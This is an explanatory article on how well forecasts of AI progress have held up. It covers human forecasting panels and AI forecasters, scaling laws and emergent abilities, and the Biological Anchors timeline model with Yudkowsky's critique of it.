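Company leaders made the boldest predictions, several of which Murphy and colleagues collected. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Amodei also predicted that AI would write 90% of American code within six months, a forecast one LEAP panelist called "a fantastic dud".

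Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. This is plausible for coding and mathematics, but the deadlines for many of their larger claims haven't passed, and most of those claims came without a probability or a test that two people would score the same way. Musk did give a probability of "~100%" that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

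Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd counts this among his own successes, since he had written that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while. This was easy to predict, because large changes in GDP or employment are unusual. The forecast also concerned only overall totals, and Murphy and colleagues cite some evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen significantly in the occupations most exposed to AI. LEAP's forecast will be a harder test, because it predicts that white-collar employment will grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, instead of the 6.8% that the past trend implies.

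The AI Digest group overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. In FRI's 2022 tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

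### Why were so many AI forecasts too slow?

Todd thinks he and others gave too much weight to an older, slower trend. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two rates.

When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days. This pace is close to METR's original long-run estimate of 207 days, even though METR had by then published much shorter doubling times for recent models. At 131 days per doubling, METR's figure for models since 2023, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours.

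But in its longer forecasts, the panel expected progress to slow to well below even the old pace. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, so at the old rate of 216 days each, the horizon would reach 8 hours in September 2027. The median expert's date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030.

Todd also blames linear thinking. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. On such a curve, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor each year. A benchmark that rises from 2% to 4% in one year will therefore rise from 10% to about 20% in a later year, but someone who thinks in percentage points will expect it to rise from 10% to only 12%.

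The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts only partly fit this explanation. Solving one problem in 15 is a score of 6.7%, so a forecast of 14% a year later multiplies the odds by 2.3. Four more years at that rate would bring the score to about 81% in 2030, while adding the same 7.3 points each year would bring it to 43%. The median expert forecast 33%, below even the linear projection. As with the time horizon, linear thinking may have contributed, but the experts also seem to have expected a slowdown.

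Habit is another possible cause. Sempere suggests that people who practise on short-term questions learn that things change more slowly than one expects, and then apply that lesson to questions where it no longer holds. Results from the 2022 tournament support this. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their caution therefore looks like a general habit rather than a particular view about AI.

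In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 8-hour horizon in 2028, and experts expected it in 2030. FRI asked the same people about AI's effect on society, on a ten-level scale, both in that survey and nine months earlier. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. For Sarma and colleagues, the advantage of a fixed panel is that a change in the average can't come from a change in who answered.

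In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but their predictions were no more accurate.

### One large miss or many small ones?

Forecasters underestimated progress on many questions, but the questions overlap. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and FRI's tournament, and a general improvement in language models raises scores on nearly every benchmark at once. These underestimates are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

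FRI's four AI questions show how much this matters. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the other group's roughly 1 in 30,000. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the stated probabilities allow, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the other group. A reader who had trusted both groups equally should therefore now favour the experts by about 65 to 1 under independence, but by less than 4 to 1 under the tightest link. The right ratio is somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower figure, because three of the four outcomes are language-model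 benchmark scores.

The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts see the years from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated failure and expect later forecasts to be more accurate. Others think AI is an exception to the usual pattern, in which the best forecasters start from historical frequencies and adjust a little, while people with one big idea do badly. In AI, people who expected more computing power to reliably produce better models have so far made better forecasts than those who were more cautious.

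The evidence can't fully distinguish between these views, but it favours some correction. Revenue also exceeded expectations, and developers can't train for it as they can for a benchmark. Forecasters also kept making these errors after they knew about the earlier ones. Moving a panel's short-term forecasts of benchmark scores towards the recent trend would be reasonable, but doing the same to its forecasts of employment or public opinion would have made them worse.

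In FRI's tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so the short-term results don't show whose long-term forecasts to believe.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, in 2026 specialized systems match or beat the best humans on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters, and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

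Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, urges caution. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's questions look from a week to ten years ahead, and that one of the two question types asks about standard data series such as interest rates. No one can have scored the ten-year forecasts yet, so the current ranking reflects shorter ones.

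AI systems still have trouble stating how uncertain they are about quantities. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions and let them search news articles published before the answers. A calibrated model's intervals would contain the true value about 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%. For answers above 100,000, most models fell below 65%.

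A model could capture every answer by giving absurdly wide intervals, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used a proper scoring rule for intervals. For a 90% interval it is

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the answer falls outside)

with lower scores better. If the answer is 22, an interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, while a wider one from 5 to 30 scores only 25. They applied the rule to logarithms so that questions with large numbers didn't dominate. On this measure the older GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5.4, because its intervals were better placed even though they captured slightly fewer answers.

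Some of these questions seem to test knowledge more than foresight. One is how much climate finance rich countries agreed in November 2024 to provide each year by 2035. Another is how many people died in an air crash in June 2025. The narrow intervals are still a fault, because a model that lacks the figure should give a wide range.

AI systems had more trouble forecasting scientific advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested six models on results that appeared after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a given advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, and no model did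 better than 53%, which is below the 57% that always answering "no" would have scored.

The yes-or-no questions were peculiar, though, because each described a very specific finding, sometimes altered to make it false. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to one true finding about opioid drugs, partly because such a narrow result seemed unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning would be sensible for an ordinary forecast. The test also included older models such as GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure the best systems in late 2026.

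All six models also dated the advances too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months. Some of this delay arises because Wu and colleagues included only advances that had happened by March 2026. A well-calibrated forecaster spreads probability over early and late dates, so its predictions will look too late if the advances that arrived late are left out. This may be why LLaMA 3.3, one of the weakest models on the other tasks, had the best score for dates. Its average prediction was July 2025, well inside the period that the questions covered.

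AI forecasters seem to make the same errors as the human panels when predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Researchers at FRI told the blog that asking a model to assume fast progress doesn't correct these errors, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

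## Predicting a new model's abilities from smaller training runs

Forecasting panels estimate what someone else's future model will score. The developer of that model can instead train several small models in the same way, fit a curve to their results, and extend it to the planned size. The developer can then check the prediction within months by training the large model, and controls most of the conditions.

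### A law for the loss

A language model learns by assigning probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next). This is the logarithmic score again, so lower is better. A loss of 2 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe the most widely used scaling law. With simpler letters, it is

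L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers use small runs to fit the positive constants A, B, α and β, as well as E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data because even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word.

Training compute C is proportional to N × D, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. At the best choice, 1% more of either lowers the loss by the same amount, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with the budget gives

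L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

If α and β were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15, and using 100 times as much compute would halve the part of the loss above E. If E were 1.7, a loss of 2.3 would fall to 2.0, and another hundredfold increase in compute would lower it only to 1.85.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of such a law. Researchers fitted L(C) = aC^b + c to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its results, they made a very accurate prediction of the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

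OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method couldn't handle problems that small models almost never solve, but a safety team would most want forecasts for tasks that current models can't yet do.

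OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a trend on a test called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been scoring lower. A curve fitted to the earlier models' scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Researchers outside OpenAI have since made similar loss forecasts in public. The Marin project trained a family of open models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest, which took 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. FriendliAI's description of the model, *About Delphi*, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and needed 300 times less compute than the full training run.

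Another reasonable law would have done worse. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018 on average, while the standard law above, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, missed by 0.149.

The small runs also need to cover many combinations of settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, the results were too noisy to show a law, but with 256 they found an accurate one. Even then, independent estimates that agreed near the tested sizes diverged at larger ones, mainly because their values for E differed.

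Most of these forecasts are single numbers, and when researchers do give ranges, they tend to be too narrow. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a simulation to show that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when the forecast goes beyond the range of compute used to fit the scaling law.

### From loss to a task score

People care about loss mainly as a guide to what a model can do. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the usual laws for loss could not accurately predict scores on individual tasks, so they used two steps:

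model size and data → loss on the task → score on the task

Both steps introduce error, and the second can magnify the error from the first. Suppose the score follows an S-shaped curve that climbs from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by 0.2. In the middle of the curve, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss moves the predicted score by about 11 percentage points. Where the score is near 1%, the same error moves it by about half a point. If all the small models score near 1%, their scores look flat, and the forecaster can't tell at what loss scores will start to climb.

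Tasks with many steps have steep performance curves. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of completing it is q¹⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising success per step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to task success, but going from 80% to 95% adds another 49. A forecaster who expects 90% per step when the truth is 95% is wrong by 5 points about the step and by 25 points about the task. (Real systems can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, which makes the curve less steep.)

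Taking the logarithm removes the distortion, since ln(q¹⁰) = 10 ln q. For HumanEval, OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, which follows a smoother curve than the rate itself. This works only if the success rate is high enough to measure, and at 50% per step the model completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then improve rapidly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among their examples. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, tests on smaller models would not predict them.

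Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring might cause the jumps. One wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, so the share of correct sums can stay near zero while the model steadily improves at single digits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that measures such as the probability of each token can improve smoothly even where accuracy jumps.

This explains many of the jumps but not all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained abrupt in Schaeffer's own analysis.

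A smooth measure can also fail to predict the score that people want to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this failure on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. A model that assigns a 30% probability to the right answer will choose it if no other option has more than 25%, but not if another option has 40%, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

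Zhao and colleagues proposed that chance in training explains some of the remaining jumps. Each training run has a random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the model's starting values. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they made 200 runs that differed only in the seed.

At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly hadn't. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so using accuracy as the measure had not created them.

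Hundreds of full training runs of a larger language model would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero while another scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. A model three times larger reached that level with only 10%. Loss on the MMLU questions also split into groups across runs, but the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak. An accurate forecast of training loss would therefore not have shown which group a run would fall into.

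Models in the low group had failed to learn the answer format, so the split doesn't show that knowledge of law or chemistry appears by luck. Resetting two layers is also only a substitute for training from scratch.

Still, when runs fall into two groups, a different kind of forecast is needed. Suppose 70% of runs would score 90% and the other 30% would score 5%. The average is 64.5%, which no run would achieve. Forecasting that average is the same mistake as forecasting a weak storm spread over two possible paths when the storm will take only one.

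Training one model at each size can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes after it. A researcher would probably mistake that size for a threshold, even though the position of the switch was due to chance.

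Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that chance plays a similar role in complete training runs. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned earlier on average.

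The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. The model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens it draws on, changed at the same time. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, most of the improvement appeared there too. This is good evidence that some jumps are real changes inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used an early internal change in much smaller models to predict such a jump about 15% of the training run before it happened.

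These experiments suggest that chance matters most near the sizes at which models begin to learn a given ability, and that larger models learn it reliably. A new leading model may be in that range for some abilities, but repeating its training even ten times would be extremely expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps in ability are.

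### How often forecasts of task scores hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or rose sharply after a flat stretch.

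The 61% of tasks classed as unpredictable may include some that are not inherently so. To count as predictable, a task's scores had to fit a straight line closely after a standard transformation of the loss. A sharp S-shaped rise fails that test even if a better method could forecast it. Some irregularity also came from how researchers ran the tests. On one set of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in one project's data but improved steadily in another's. The projects had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

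Average accuracy across several tasks is easier to predict than accuracy on any one task, because irregularities in separate tasks partly cancel out. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve when plotted against loss, across model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data. A developer can therefore forecast general competence more confidently than a particular skill, but many safety questions concern particular skills.

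A newer method tackles the flat stretch directly. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a test easier by giving models part of the solution, so that even small models get some answers right. They then fit one curve to compute and help together. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

In this formula, C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the three β values come from the fit. Raising H by β₁/β₂ has the same effect as multiplying training compute by ten. Results with help therefore show how steep the curve is, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

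One test of this method used the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 2%, while the largest model, trained with 10²³, scored 25.9%. A hinted scaling law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the hinted method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

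The best results required repeated runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used several seeds at most compute levels, their average error on GSM8K was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used only the original seed at each level.

These were hindcasts, because the large models already existed when the researchers designed the method. The most accurate version also mixed each small model's predictions with those of a stronger model that was given the solution. The simpler versions need only worked solutions, but even those will be scarce for problems that nobody has solved.

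### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly follow the main training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. The score can't rise for ever, so researchers fit a curve with a ceiling. A common form is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

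*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that a curve of this type, fitted to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, closely predicted the rest of it. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. But training methods differed in the maximum performance they could reach, and some that looked better with little compute fell behind with more.

Estimating the ceiling from a short run is much harder because curves with different ceilings look alike early on, as they do with METR's time horizons. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that researchers can't identify the ceiling reliably unless runs are long enough to approach it. In its experiments, however, the loss after the main training strongly predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

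All these forecasts are also narrow. The fitted curve assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and it predicts scores on new problems of the same kind. It doesn't show how well training on mathematics will carry over to other skills, such as finding security flaws.

### Chance, measurement and choice

For practical purposes, the differences between seeds are intrinsic uncertainty. Repeating small runs lets a developer estimate the odds of each outcome, but no one has a general way to tell a particular run's outcome in advance. An internal warning sign may help once training is under way, as in Howe's experiments.

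When a pass mark causes a jump, the forecaster can choose a smoother measure, which often shows steady progress. The jump can still matter in practice, because someone who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly cares when the success rate rises from 11% to 60%.

Forecasters can't use repeated runs or better measures to predict what developers will choose to train. A scaling law's forecast depends on the developer using the planned data and methods. In the MMLU experiment, most runs failed when the share of test-like questions was 5%, but all of them scored at least at chance level when it was raised above 20%. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 scored 92% on the test, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's report doesn't show how much of the gain came from including that data, but a scaling law fitted to models trained without such data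 could not have predicted its effect.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) uses thousands of model results to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Limits fitted to earlier models mostly held for later ones, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. One likely reason is that developers put more effort into teaching mathematics after pretraining.

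Outsiders often lack the inputs too, as Costa found. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. Even with OpenAI's own scaling law, an outsider in 2022 would have had to guess how much compute the company would use and when.

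## Biological Anchors: dating advanced AI from computing power

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked in reverse and tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to train "transformative AI" and when someone would be able to afford it. The term means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

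Cotra still relied on trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms, but she also stated what she thought drives progress and how those factors combine. Others could therefore check each input separately, long before anyone knew the outcome.

### Estimating the computation from biology

No one had trained a transformative model, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took reference points, or anchors, from biology. She put the most weight on comparisons with the human brain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, and each fires about once a second. If each firing counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra guessed that AI would be somewhat less efficient and used 10¹⁶. She estimated that a neural network doing that many operations a second, built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

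Her formula for the cost of training it was

training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations per second of experience, and H is the length of one training example in seconds. KP^α is the number of examples needed to train a model with P parameters, where K and α are estimated from how existing networks learn.

Cotra called H the effective horizon, meaning how much experience a model must go through before it gets feedback on its performance. (METR's time horizon is a different measure.) A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a company might get none for years. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and H was her biggest source of uncertainty.

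For example, with 10¹⁵ examples of one second each, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ operations. If each example lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, it takes 10³⁸. Cotra's median estimates covered about the same range. GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

She split the brain comparison into short, medium and long horizons, and added three other anchors:

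- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain does while growing up, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ in total.
- The genome anchor assumes that the model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' brains over the whole of evolution, most of it in nematode worms.

Each anchor gave a probability distribution for the computation required, not a single number. Cotra shared 90% of the weight among the six and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. If wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, and C(t) is the computation that the largest project can afford in year t, adjusted for better algorithms, then

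P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(requirement under anchor i ≤ C(t))

Suppose there were only two anchors, with weights of 60% and 40%. If the budget in some year had an 80% chance of being enough under the first and a 10% chance under the second, the overall probability would be 52%. Repeating this for every year gives the distribution of dates.

### How long the gap takes to close

The requirement is some number of factors of ten, or orders of magnitude, above what anyone can afford today. Call that number G. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it has grown by g^T after T years. The gap closes when g^T = 10^G, so

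T = G / log₁₀(g)

A gap of ten orders of magnitude, for example, closes in about 33 years if effective compute doubles every year, and in 8.5 years if it grows 15-fold every year.

The forecast date is more sensitive to a mistake in g than to one in G, because a mistake in g compounds every year. A tenfold error in G moves the date by 3.3 years at the slower growth rate and by ten months at the faster one. A forecaster who assumes doubling when the true growth is 15-fold will be 25 years too late. With the correct growth rate, they would have to overestimate the requirement by 29 orders of magnitude to be that late.

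The formula assumes a constant growth rate, g, which can't be right over several decades. Spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever, so g should eventually fall. It could also rise if AI starts to help with its own development.

### Adding AI that helps with research

Tom Davidson added that possibility in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Where Cotra had used a single threshold for transformative AI, Davidson tracked the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his model, growth in effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. This speeds up the research and attracts investment, so effective compute grows faster and AI takes over the next tasks sooner.

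Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Effective compute initially grew about 2.5-fold a year in his model. At that rate the increase would take ten years, but in his simulation it took about three.

Even so, the median date for AGI moved only from 2053 to 2043. The feedback is strong only once AI can do much of the research, and most of the years until AGI come before that.

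### Which inputs were wrong

By 2025, the forecasts could be checked against five years of data. John Crox published a report card grading Davidson's model against Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander (2026) applied the findings to Cotra's forecast as well in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, even though they made their forecasts before most of the data centres existed. Both ignored the possibility that developers would train their largest models for longer. Their big mistake was to expect better algorithms to make training only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI put the figure at 200%, a tripling.

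Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, a model from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't work directly on a model that no one has built, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She also warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

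The rates look fairly similar until they compound for a decade.

| Rate | Time for the requirement to halve | Reduction after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (midpoint) | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 180-fold |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 7.6 months | 59,000-fold |

Cotra's adjustment made the error worse, but her estimate would have been far too low even if she had used the study's rate unchanged. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains.

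Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Closing the gap of ten orders of magnitude described above would take 18 years at the expected rate and just under ten at the actual one. The 3.6 figure may be a mistake, since Alexander also gives it as the measured growth of physical computation alone. Crox puts the starting rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold a year, at which closing the gap would take 25 years. The error is large with either figure, but algorithms explain less of it if the lower one is correct.

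Alexander also reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates, but that date also depends on a second change Crox made. The new growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This assumption cut the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, and would have moved the date to 2032 by itself. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after considering other scenarios.

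Crox admits that the 2.5% is a guess, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible. If he is right, though, Davidson's G was too high by almost four orders of magnitude, in addition to the error in the growth rate.

No one can score the forecast dates yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Alexander calls a median in the 2050s implausible because most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. But the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still said 2050 this spring, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it comes before 2100. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, that will favour a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance over Cotra, who gave it 10%, by five to one.

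### Does the brain tell us anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method years before these audits in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He argues that when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. Ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can barely measure the second and know almost nothing about the third.

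Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive, because no one knew how to turn that much computation into a mind. Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computation is no better a guide to AGI than its power consumption of 20 watts, since engineers will build AGI differently from the brain and the computation it needs will depend on the methods of the day.

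Yudkowsky did not think that averaging several anchors helped: "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". He also doubted that a steady halving time could describe new methods. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every two or three years, a programmer in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as it used. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because in 2006 no one knew how to train networks that deep.

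Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He pointed out that Cotra did not assume that modern deep learning would produce transformative AI, and that she thought her median would be useful even if transformative AI came by a very different path. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still valued the method for limiting the range of dates. He reasoned that if brute force would work by the 2050s, a cleverer method can only bring the date forward.

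This defence works only if brute force would succeed. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Jennifer Lin raised a related problem in a prize-winning review of the report. She notes that no one knows how to specify a set of designs that a computer could search efficiently and that includes one capable of becoming AGI, so repeating evolution's computation might not produce AGI. The evolution anchor may therefore not set an upper limit on the computation needed, even though evolution did produce intelligence.

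Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that his own position has a gap too. If the anchors carry no information, he can't use them to show that Cotra's dates are too late. He makes two separate claims, that the method reveals very little and that he expects AGI sooner for other reasons.

Since 2020, Cotra's picture of how AI would progress has held up better than her dates. Developers got better models mainly by using more computation, improvements in algorithms acted much like a multiplier on that computation, and no entirely new approach has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-style models looks too pessimistic, although recent models don't test it cleanly, because developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. Alexander regards the longer reasoning as a kink in the trend, not the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky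 had in mind. But Cotra's training formula leaves out this way of turning computation into ability, which supports Yudkowsky's view at least slightly.

Yudkowsky was probably right that Biological Anchors forecast AGI too late. He expected it before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better in the meantime. So far, early success for deep learning looks more likely.

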